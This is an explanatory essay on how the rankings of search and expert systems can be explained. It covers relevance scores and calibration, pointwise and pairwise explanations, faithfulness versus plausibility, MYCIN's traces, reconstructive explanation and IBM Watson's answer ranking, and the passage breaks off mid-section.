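# Explaining why an automated system ranked its answers as it did

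## What a ranking system computes and what there is to explain

Many automated systems answer a question with a list. A web search engine returns pages, a clinical search tool returns passages from treatment guidelines, and a recruitment tool returns applicants. The system computes a number for each candidate, called a relevance score, and sorts the candidates from highest score to lowest to produce an answer ranking. People who act on such a list often ask for the reasons behind it. A doctor may want to know why one guideline ranks above another, or a patent examiner why an obscure filing came first. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Sen and colleagues, 2023) singles out patent and legal search as tasks where explanations are particularly useful to the person searching. Anyone explaining a ranking has to deal with both what the system computed and what a reader would accept as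 a good reason, and these often differ.

### From a question to a sorted list

A large collection holds too many documents for an accurate model to score them all while the user waits, so search systems work in stages. A fast first search picks out candidates. A slower, more accurate model, called the reranker, then gives each candidate a new score, and the system sorts the candidates by these scores. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), production systems typically cut millions of documents to about 1,000 and then to about 50 before running the most compute-intensive model, which takes about 10 to 50 milliseconds to score those 50.

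The first search often uses BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. A person can redo the sum by hand, and Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, report that researchers generally regard BM25 as explainable in itself. Newer systems often use a bi-encoder instead, a neural network that turns the question and each document separately into lists of numbers and compares the lists. The reranker is commonly a cross-encoder, which processes the question and one candidate as a single text and outputs a score. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a search tool for the clinical guidelines of NICE, a British health body, in which a bi-encoder finds passages and a cross-encoder rescores only the top ones because it needs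 more computation.

Language models can rerank documents in two ways. An engineer can ask the model whether a passage answers the query and use the probability of "yes" as the score, as *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) does. Or the engineer can give the model a batch of candidates and have it write out an order. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) applies this second method to the top 100 documents, 20 at a time, starting from the bottom and moving up in steps of 10. A model that writes out an order may not compute a score for each document, so there may be no individual score to explain.

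The reranker scores only the documents that the first search finds, so its scores can't explain why a document the search missed is absent from the final ranking. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) cites earlier findings that the quality of the first search strongly affects the final result, and that reranking 20 good candidates can match or beat reranking 100.

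### A good order without true probabilities

Reranker scores often lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, but sorting uses only their order. If a system adds 0.2 to every score for a query, the list stays the same, and Dinzinger and colleagues point out that the error formulas common in training rankers are also unaffected by such a shift. Training of this kind does not ensure that scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 per cent of all candidates with a score of 0.7 are relevant.

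Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared the scores of seven models with the judgments of human assessors and found none of them calibrated. On a test set of 2,786 judged pairs of question and passage, only 66 per cent of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, although its vendor, TypeSafe, promises calibrated probabilities. The equivalent figure was 64 per cent for the open language model FLAN-UL2 and 42 per cent for MiniLM, a small cross-encoder. Zhuang and colleagues then replaced each score *p* with σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*), where logit turns a probability into log-odds, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and *a* and *b* are two numbers fitted to the human labels of an earlier year. Jev's mean squared error fell from 0.213 to 0.147. Since *a* is positive, the corrected score always rises with the old one, so the correction left the ranking unchanged.

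Jev did better in the tests by Dinzinger and colleagues, who covered more years and put all the candidates into the model's input at once, but the result depended on one sentence of the prompt. When they asked whether a document answers the query, Jev's probabilities differed from the observed rates by 0.075 on average. When they asked whether it is "relevant", with a looser definition, the average difference rose to 0.224. The quality of the ranking hardly changed. A score can be calibrated only against some definition of relevance, which somebody has to choose.

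Vendors give their customers similar warnings. According to Cohere's *reranking best practices*, guidance from a company that sells a reranker, the rank is the most important output, the score depends on the query, and nobody can assume that a document at 0.91 is twice as relevant as one at 0.04. Pinecone's *rerank results*, documentation from a database company that offers the same reranker, adds that scores from a new version are not directly comparable with the old version's. Customers can still sort by score after an upgrade, but they must reset any fixed cut-off. These warnings matter for explanation because showing scores to users is one of the uses that suffer from poor calibration, according to *CREST* (2025), a paper on searching fault reports at the telecommunications firm Ericsson. Telling users that an answer scored 0.93 accurately reports the computation, but telling them that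 it is 93 per cent likely to be right is a further claim that is usually unsupported.

### Explaining a score, a preference and a whole order

An invented example makes it possible to check every step. A hospital pharmacist asks about the dose of a drug, and the search tool returns three passages: A from a commercial website, B from a national guideline, C from a recent conference abstract. The tool rates each passage from 0 to 1 on three features and computes

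score = 0.5 × word match + 0.3 × source quality + 0.2 × recency.

| | Word match | Source quality | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.53 |
| B minus A | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.01 |

The pharmacist may ask why B scored 0.63. Saha and colleagues call an answer to this question a pointwise explanation, because it concerns one candidate. The table shows that word match contributed 0.30, source quality 0.27 and recency 0.06.

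Asking why B ranks above A calls for a pairwise explanation, which gives a different answer. It multiplies each weight by the difference between the two passages on that feature. Word match lowers B's score relative to A's by 0.10 and recency lowers it by 0.04, but source quality raises it by 0.15, so B wins by 0.01. The feature that contributes most to B's score therefore counts against ranking B above A, and a pharmacist who saw only the pointwise account would probably draw the wrong conclusion. The explanation also depends on which passage B is compared with. Against C, word match (+0.10) and source quality (+0.12) both favour B, and recency (−0.12) counts against it.

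Pairwise differences also suit rankings because they leave out anything that adds the same amount to every score. If the tool added 0.2 to all three scores, the order would not change, and the gap between B and A would still be 0.01, made up of the same parts. A pointwise account would have to include the extra 0.2 even though it has no effect on the list.

A listwise explanation accounts for the whole order, B, A, C. Word match alone would produce A, B, C, and source quality alone would produce B, C, A. Using both with their weights, and leaving out recency, gives B 0.57, A 0.52 and C 0.35, which matches the system's order. "Word match and source quality, weighted five to three" is therefore a short listwise explanation of this ranking.

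Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, use Kendall's tau to measure how well such an account reproduces a ranking. Tau is the difference between the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Word match alone gets two of the three pairs right, so its tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The combined account gets a tau of 1. For rankers too complex to read, Singh and Anand look for extra query words that let a simple formula such as BM25 reproduce the order. In their example, two rankers return different top documents for the query "afghan flag". The words for one include "war", "soldier" and "defeat", and the words for the other include "pole", "mast" and "anthem". These words show how each ranker interpreted the query, which the top documents alone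 would not make clear.

The same three terms also describe ways of training a ranker. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025) uses them to distinguish whether the training error is calculated for one document, a pair or a list. A ranker trained listwise may still give each candidate its own score, which someone can then explain pointwise.

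Few modern rerankers are weighted sums. A neural network has no single weight for a feature such as "source quality", so researchers have to estimate how much each feature contributed. One method uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

### What the system did and what the user reads

A system's line of reasoning is the series of steps it actually takes to reach its scores or its order. In the example, these are three multiplications and a sum for each passage, and then a sort. The line of explanation is the series of steps the user sees. Both terms come from work on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, contrasts two ways of explaining such a program. Engineers traditionally recorded the program's steps and showed the user a shortened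 or rearranged version. In the newer, "reconstructive" approach, a separate process builds its own plausible path between parts of the original reasoning.

There are good reasons to let the two lines differ. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) argues that a record of detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, and that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add other information. Wick notes that human experts similarly remember part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest, for instance from textbooks. But a reconstruction misleads users if they take it for a report of what the program did.

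A justification is an argument, from evidence or domain knowledge, that an answer is right, whatever the system computed. If the guideline in passage B rests on a careful review of clinical trials, that is a good reason to follow it, even though the tool in the example never processed any trials. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction between a correct argument for an answer and an accurate account of how a model reached it.

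*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the reasoning that determined the output, from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader. Suppose the tool shows the pharmacist, "B ranks above A because its wording closely matches your question." This sounds right, and word match is the largest part of B's score, but it is false as an explanation of the order because A matches the question better. Changing B's features one at a time confirms this. If B had A's word match of 0.8, it would score 0.73 and still come first, but if it had A's source quality of 0.4, it would score 0.48 and drop to last place.

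To find out why B beats A, the tester has to replace B's value for a feature with A's value, rather than set it to zero. Setting B's word match to zero would also send B to last place, at 0.33, and a careless tester would conclude that the false explanation had passed. But B leads by so little that deleting any one of its features, even recency, would move it out of first place. A faithful explanation would also include the margin of 0.01, because a pharmacist ought to know how narrowly B ranked first.

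Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

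Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show what the model had relied on. Appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, should therefore be measured separately from the accuracy of the explanation.

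They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. The listwise account above, for example, reproduces the order perfectly but omits recency, which the tool did use. Two systems can produce the same list in different ways, so a tau of 1 on one query is weak evidence that an explanation matches the tool's reasoning. Better evidence is hard to get. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), there is no agreed measure of faithfulness, and research on language models' explanations of their own answers has put too much weight on plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem as open, since researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can vary with the task and the model.

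Explanations of rankings come in several forms, some much closer to the computation than others. A rule trace lists the rules an expert system applied, in the order it applied them. An evidence profile groups a learned ranker's many features into a few kinds of evidence and shows how much each kind counted for or against a candidate. An attribution gives each word or feature a number for its contribution to a score or an order. That number is exact in the pharmacist's tool, but usually an estimate in a neural network. A citation points to a source, which may justify the answer whether or not it influenced the ranking. Some language models, such as Rank1, a reranker tested in *NeuCLIRBench*, write reasoning text before giving a score or order, but only a test can show whether the score depends on that text.

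## Expert systems, 1975 to 1999: physicians and auditors ask for reasons

Rule traces originated in programs that advised doctors. In a 1980 editorial, Edward Shortliffe, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford University, asked for programs that would give doctors "a line of reasoning that is familiar" in place of statistical theory. A doctor who understood the reasoning could then decide whether to take the advice.

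Anthony Gorry, at MIT, had come to a similar view some years earlier. His group had written a program to help diagnose acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a statistical method for choosing between actions. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the Stanford project, the program made good decisions, but Gorry thought it too limited to help clinicians. He wrote in 1973 that for experts to use and improve a program directly, it had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand. It also had to identify the facts and steps behind each conclusion, so that the expert could correct any that were wrong.

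The Stanford researchers also wanted explanations for other purposes, which their history lists as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) hope that explanations may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate. Persuading doctors and helping them judge the advice lead to the same decision when the advice is right. When it is wrong, doctors who can judge it will reject it, and an explanation that persuades them to accept it does harm.

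### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. These are eight of the statements with their average ratings:

| A consultation program should | Mean rating |
|---|---|
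| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

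The physicians rated explaining decisions highest of the 15 statements, and they differed less about it than about any other. Their rating for simulating physicians' thought processes gives some support to Shortliffe's call for familiar reasoning, though it was less than half the rating for explaining decisions.

Physicians who rated the two accuracy statements negatively may still have cared a great deal about mistakes. Both statements contain the word "never", so these physicians were refusing to make perfection a condition. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will accept a program that performs as well as a human expert, provided it can also explain itself and seems reasonable to work with. They add that physicians will reject a program that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. That claim goes beyond their data, because the physicians rated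 each demand separately and didn't have to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did.

The sample was also unusual, because 85 of the 146 physicians had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, of whom 41 per cent replied. The tutorial group expected computers to do more good than the comparison group did, but the two groups made much the same demands, so recruiting from the tutorial is a smaller problem than it first appears. The comparison leaves out the 88 doctors who did not reply, and they might have answered differently. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to American physicians, yet write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a nationwide survey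 to produce very different results.

The survey recorded what respondents said they wanted, and 46 per cent of them had no experience of computing. It is easy to agree that a program should explain itself, but reading its explanations takes time in a busy clinic. Later authors nevertheless treated the result as a finding about behaviour. Wick, for example, cites the survey for the claim that users' acceptance of an expert system depends critically on its ability to explain its decisions. A year after Wick, Ye and Johnson (1995) observed in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was little empirical evidence that explanations influenced users' confidence or their acceptance of advice.

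### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Shortliffe's program, MYCIN, advised on antibiotics for patients with meningitis or with bacteria in the blood. Its medical knowledge was mainly if-then rules that the Stanford team obtained from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is gram-negative on a standard staining test and round in shape, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

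The 0.8 is a certainty factor. Certainty factors run from −1 for a statement known to be false, through 0 for no evidence either way, to +1 for a statement known to be true. A rule's factor is the strength of belief in its conclusion when its conditions definitely hold. When the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the factor of the least certain condition. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.4 and 0.5 together give 0.7. MYCIN can therefore finish with several candidate organisms, each with a certainty factor, much as a search engine finishes with scored documents.

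MYCIN reaches these numbers by working backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve it. The conditions of those rules become further goals, which MYCIN achieves by applying more rules or by asking the doctor. It records this process in a "history tree", including which rules it tried for each goal, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why.

Explanations for doctors grew out of a debugging tool. Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule MYCIN was applying. At a weekly meeting his colleagues recognised that the same display in English would partly justify each of MYCIN's questions to a doctor. All the rules used only about 60 basic functions, so the team could automate the translation with an English template for each function. Randall Davis, another member of the project, then turned the command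 into WHY, which moves up the history tree, and added HOW, which moves down it.

Scott and colleagues show a consultation that uses both commands. When MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions, since it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

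The doctor types WHY again and moves up one level. MYCIN responds that it needs the category to identify the organism, and displays Rule 003. Under this rule, because the blood culture came from a sterile source, any member of the family whose oxygen needs match the organism's becomes a candidate, with a factor of 0.9. The doctor can also go down the chain and ask HOW the program established that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gave a factor of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). If the doctor asks HOW it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

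This accurately describes the computation, but the doctor has to know where to look. Suppose the infection did not come from the hospital and every finding is certain except the one about oxygen, at 0.8. Rule 037 then supports the Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the certainty of its weakest condition times the rule's own factor. The reply to WHY lists the oxygen finding among the facts already "established" and prints the rule's factor, but omits the uncertainty about oxygen and the 0.64. The doctor discovers the weak condition only by asking HOW about it, and must then do the multiplication.

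A trace could still help a doctor catch a serious mistake. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor answers no. MYCIN then uses Rule 343 to conclude that the patient is not immunosuppressed, and Rule 395 to conclude, without asking directly, that the patient has not received corticosteroids, drugs that impair the immune response. That rules out Rule 543, which would have pointed to *E. coli* with a factor of 0.4 and to *Klebsiella* with 0.2.

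After the consultation, the doctor asks whether the program considered steroids. MYCIN's output states that Rule 543 could have used this fact but that the program already "knew" the condition to be false. The doctor asks how it knew, and MYCIN lists Rule 395 and the last question before that conclusion, question 23, about the compromised host. A doctor who knows that the patient takes steroids can now see which answer caused the error. A fluent paragraph about the usual causes of meningitis would not have revealed the problem, even if it were medically sound.

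### What a trace leaves out

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, used MYCIN's rules to train medical students in his tutoring program, GUIDON. He was surprised by how little explanations based on traces of those rules could help a student. One of the rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A trace can show that this rule applied to a seven-year-old patient, but not that tetracycline settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because nobody had put those facts into the program.

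Clancey sorts MYCIN's rules by what justifies them. A rule may rest on the identifying properties of an organism, on a definition, or on common knowledge, such as the fact that a male patient is not pregnant. Naming that property, definition or fact is enough to explain the rule. Causal rules are harder to explain because they depend on a disease process that they don't describe. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively, so asking the specialist who supplied a rule may not recover its justification.

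Experts may need the missing facts less than students do. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule that combines carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside. The rule does not mention that these two antibiotics reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A specialist would probably know this, but a novice would learn only that the program recommends two drugs.

Traces also reveal little about why a consultation took the course it did. Rule 543 lists the condition about meningitis before the condition about bacteria, and MYCIN followed that order without any record of the reason. It tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them and often meant nothing. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN could ask about alcohol first simply because 535 is the lower number. A student who took the sequence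 of questions as a model of medical reasoning would be learning partly from the order in which people had entered the rules.

The same gap affects the order of the diagnoses. If a doctor asks why Rule 543 puts *E. coli* ahead of *Klebsiella*, the trace shows only that the rule gives *E. coli* 0.4 and *Klebsiella* 0.2. Clancey reports that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix probability with a judgment of costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. *E. coli* might lead because it is more common in such patients, because overlooking it would be more dangerous, or both. The rule doesn't record which reason applies, though a doctor deciding which organisms to treat would want to know.

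A reply to WHY usually displayed a single rule, so a user who wanted the overall argument had to ask for the rules one at a time. MYCIN could merge several rules into one reply if the user typed a number after WHY, but Wallis and Shortliffe found that people seldom used this feature. They contrast MYCIN with BLAH, a system that Weiner based on studies of how people explain decisions to one another. BLAH could summarise a whole chain of reasoning, and it presented the differences between alternatives before their similarities. This order suits an explanation of why one candidate ranked above another.

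### Building the reasons into the program

William Swartout, also at MIT, argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that programs lack justifications because the programmer needs that knowledge only while writing the code, and the finished code runs without it. Translating the code or its trace into English can therefore describe what the program did, but cannot show that it was reasonable. Engineers could attach a prepared paragraph to each rule, but the paragraph would not update when somebody changed the rule.

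Swartout's solution was to have a program write the expert system and record its decisions. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT and Tufts that adjusted the dose of a heart drug. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, calls the result a system for both creating and explaining consulting programs. In Wallis and Shortliffe's summary, a specialist supplies facts about the field, called the domain model, and general principles for acting on them. A subprogram called the Writer uses both to construct the advisory program and records how it did so. When a user asks for a justification, XPLAIN draws on this record, the facts and the principles. It also tracks which kinds of user are likely to be interested in each piece of code, so that it can leave out what a particular user doesn't need.

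The tetracycline rule can illustrate the method, although XPLAIN dealt with digitalis. The domain model would contain the fact that tetracycline damages developing teeth and bones. One principle would be to avoid drugs that do lasting harm to a particular group of patients. The Writer would combine the fact and the principle to produce the rule about children under eight, and record that it had used them. A student who asked why the rule exists could then read about the damage to teeth.

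An explanation of this kind describes how the rule got into the program. When the finished program advises on a patient, it applies the rule without consulting the facts about teeth, but those facts did produce the rule. XPLAIN's justifications therefore have a real connection with the program's behaviour, which an explanation written afterwards may lack. Wick calls the explanations excellent but considers the information best suited to the engineers who build such systems.

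Clancey set out to make more of the knowledge explicit. He distinguished three things that an explanation of the steroids rule would need besides the rule itself:

- The strategy is the plan that makes the question worth asking. Here it is to look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses.
- The structure consists of the categories that connect the plan to medicine. Steroids belong to the factors that compromise a patient's defences, and such factors suggest unusual organisms.
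- The support is the causal argument. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by Enterobacteriaceae that normally live in the body.

Clancey's next program, NEOMYCIN, stored much of its strategy as general rules that mention no particular disease, so it could answer WHY and HOW questions about its plan as well as its medical rules. But *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that simply translating a general rule into English makes a poor explanation, because the user needs to know what "factors that widen the range of diagnoses" means for the particular patient.

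Wallis and Shortliffe's experimental program adjusted the amount of detail in its explanations to the reader. It gave each concept a number for its complexity, and each user chose a level of expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned only concepts whose complexity lay between the user's level and an upper limit, by default two points higher. In one example, it explains how hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the parathyroid glands, causes kidney stones. A user at level 3 reads that the condition raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit from 5 to 7 and adds that bone breaks down faster and that calcium in the urine increases.

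When the program skipped a concept, it joined the concepts on either side with a broader statement, so a chain from A through B to C became "A leads to C". It also gave concepts a separate number for importance, because some ideas belong in an explanation even when they are complex. The short version omits steps, but every statement in it summarises a step in the full chain. A user can ask for more detail to get closer to the line of reasoning.

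### Reconstructing an explanation afterwards

Swartout and Clancey changed the program so that it contained better reasons. Wick and Thompson's reconstructive approach left the explanation to a separate explainer. According to Wick, this gives engineers more freedom. If the best method for solving a problem is too complicated for users to follow, the explainer can show them a simpler method that leads to the same answer.

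*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a system that explains lathe plans without any record of how the planning program found them. A lathe plan lists a series of cuts through a piece of metal and gives the cutting tool, speed, depth and feed rate for each. The system takes the finished plan, the description of the workpiece and a store of knowledge, and searches for arguments that support whatever the user has questioned. The store links each formal rule to the text it came from and, in many cases, to a reason. For example, the reason stored with a rule that limits speed and feed for rough cuts in cast iron is that the cutting tool would otherwise wear heavily.

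Users of the tool can ask why the plan has a certain feature, why it lacks another, or what source a rule comes from. The answers can draw on knowledge that the planning program never used. Kühn and Birk point out that the tool can justify a plan made by a human expert or the user equally well. This makes it useful as an independent check on the plan. But because the tool gives the same argument whoever made the plan, that argument doesn't describe how the plan was made.

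Like Wick and Thompson, Kühn and Birk would reserve the trace for engineers, who have to verify that the system works correctly. A machinist mainly wants to know whether the plan is good, and arguments about tool wear answer that question better. Kühn and Birk also discuss whether a merely reconstructive explanation deceives the user. That depends largely on how the interface words it. "This feed rate is suitable because a higher one would wear out the tool" can be true however the planner chose the rate, but the reconstruction provides no evidence for "The system chose this feed rate because a higher one would wear out the tool."

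MYCIN's questions show how much the two accounts can differ. A reconstructive explainer could say that MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because alcoholism is an important risk factor that a careful doctor settles early. A medical student could easily follow this explanation and might learn from it. But if Rule 535 prompted the first question and Rule 543 the second, the actual reason was that somebody had entered Rule 535 earlier. An engineer who believed the medical explanation would never find out that the order of the questions was an accident.

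A reconstructed explanation can do more harm when a program reaches the right answer through a faulty rule. If such a rule happens to select the correct antibiotic for one patient, a reconstruction could find sound medical arguments for that antibiotic, and the doctor would gain confidence in a program that may choose wrongly for the next patient. A trace would at least show the faulty rule. If the program selects the wrong antibiotic, the explainer may fail to find a good argument, and that failure could serve as a warning. Wick similarly suggests that trying to justify rules a system has learned from experience might uncover exceptions to them. This works only if the explainer is allowed to report that it found no good argument, instead of producing the most plausible one available.

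Even so, researchers increasingly favoured reconstruction. Participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation was a problem-solving task in its own right. Wick reports that by a 1993 workshop, most participants agreed that it was. The trade-off between clarity and faithfulness remained, and it arises again in the reasoning text that language models write.

### What changed the auditors' minds

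Ye and Johnson tested whether explanations change what professionals believe. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic auditing tasks. The auditors received three types of explanation: trace, justification and strategy. For the tetracycline rule, a trace would show that the child is seven and that a rule excludes the drug for children under eight. A justification would describe the damage to teeth and bones, and a strategy explanation would set out the program's plan for choosing between drugs.

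The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most. This fits what Clancey found with students and what Kühn and Birk expected of machinists. People who have to act on a conclusion want reasons to believe it, and the number of the rule that produced it gives them little reason. A laboratory study of twenty people is too small to establish how much difference each type of explanation makes, but it observed how people responded to explanations, whereas Teach and Shortliffe had only asked for opinions.

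The result is less reassuring about whether explanations are faithful to the computation. In a program like MYCIN, the justification of a rule lies outside the rules, so a designer can supply the type of explanation that persuaded auditors most without consulting the computation. A designer who wanted only acceptance would have little reason to show a trace, even though an auditor looking for a faulty rule would have good reason to ask for one.

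Ye and Johnson report changes in belief without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Their experiment therefore shows that explanations can increase acceptance, but not that they help auditors accept the right conclusions and reject the wrong ones. Ye and Johnson expect the results to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. Those are the fields where a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation is most likely to go unnoticed.

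In research on the "explanation effect", people who considered an explanation for a conclusion became more inclined to agree with it, even when they were meant to review it critically. Auditors are paid to be sceptical of the accounts they examine, so an explanation that makes them more agreeable could weaken the review it is meant to support. The effect doesn't prove that Ye and Johnson's auditors were misled, because they were right to believe the system's conclusions more strongly if those conclusions were sound.

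Invented figures show why acceptance alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a system produces 100 conclusions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right conclusions accepted | Wrong conclusions accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 | 70 + 10 = 80 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 96 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

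Explanations raise the number of conclusions the auditor accepts from 80 to 96, but the auditor makes the same number of correct decisions as before, because eight of the additional conclusions are right and eight are wrong. If accepting a wrong conclusion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may when an auditor approves false accounts, the client is worse off with the explanations. To detect this, an experimenter has to include advice known to be wrong and count how often people reject it, as many experiments on reliance in the 2020s do.

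## IBM Watson, 2007 to 2017: explaining a learned ranking of answers

IBM's Watson, a question-answering system built for the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, ranked its answers with weights learned from thousands of old quiz questions. Nobody had chosen those weights, whereas MYCIN's certainty factors came from specialists, whom an engineer could ask why a rule had a factor of 0.8. IBM settled on Watson's architecture, called DeepQA, in late 2007, and Watson beat two of the show's best players in 2011. IBM then adapted it for doctors, who would want to know why one diagnosis ranked above another.

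### From a clue to a ranked list

A wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* costs money, so before pressing the buzzer Watson had to estimate how likely its best answer was to be correct. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) wanted it to answer about 70 per cent of the clues, get more than 80 per cent of those right, and take no more than three seconds over each.

DeepQA first searches a store of encyclopedias, news reports, databases and other sources, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. The team tuned this search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of questions. A quick filter then cuts the list to about 100. For each remaining candidate, DeepQA looks for passages that contain both the candidate and the words of the question. More than 50 programs called scorers then each rate one aspect of the evidence.

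For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", one passage Watson found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score. Another scorer compares the logical structure of the two sentences and scores Nixon higher, because he is the person pardoned. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a scorer that checks dates rules out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and leaves Cervantes.

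Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, describe how the system combines these scores. It uses logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ))

Each *x* is a feature, usually the output of a scorer, and each β is a weight. The sum in the inner brackets is the log-odds that the candidate is right. The team fitted the weights to about 25,000 *Jeopardy!* questions with known answers, which produced 5.7 million question-candidate pairs, each with 550 features. They also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

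DeepQA applies this formula in seven phases. The first phase keeps the best 100 candidates. A later phase merges different names for the same answer, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", and combines their evidence. Another re-ranks only the top five. The confidence from one phase can be used as a feature in the next.

In training, wrong candidate answers outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1. Gondek and colleagues counted each wrong candidate as half an example because this worked best in their tests. In a well-fitted logistic regression, halving the weight of wrong examples doubles the computed odds, so a candidate with an even chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.67. The ranking stays the same, but the confidence is too high unless a later step corrects it.

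### Why the weights explain so little

Within one phase, logistic regression allows an exact explanation of why one answer ranked above another, as in the hospital pharmacist's search tool, but with log-odds in place of scores. However, the explanation could run to 550 lines, most of which a doctor would find hard to interpret.

Programmers wrote the scorers independently, so some features are probabilities and others are counts, and their weights are not directly comparable. Several features also measure much the same thing, such as whether a candidate is the right type of answer. Training can divide the weight among overlapping features almost arbitrarily, so a small weight does not mean the evidence was unimportant. A scorer that compares dates produces no value for a clue without a date, and DeepQA can add a feature that flags the missing value and has its own weight. The team's treatment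 of missing values raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but a missing date score is an odd explanation for preferring an answer.

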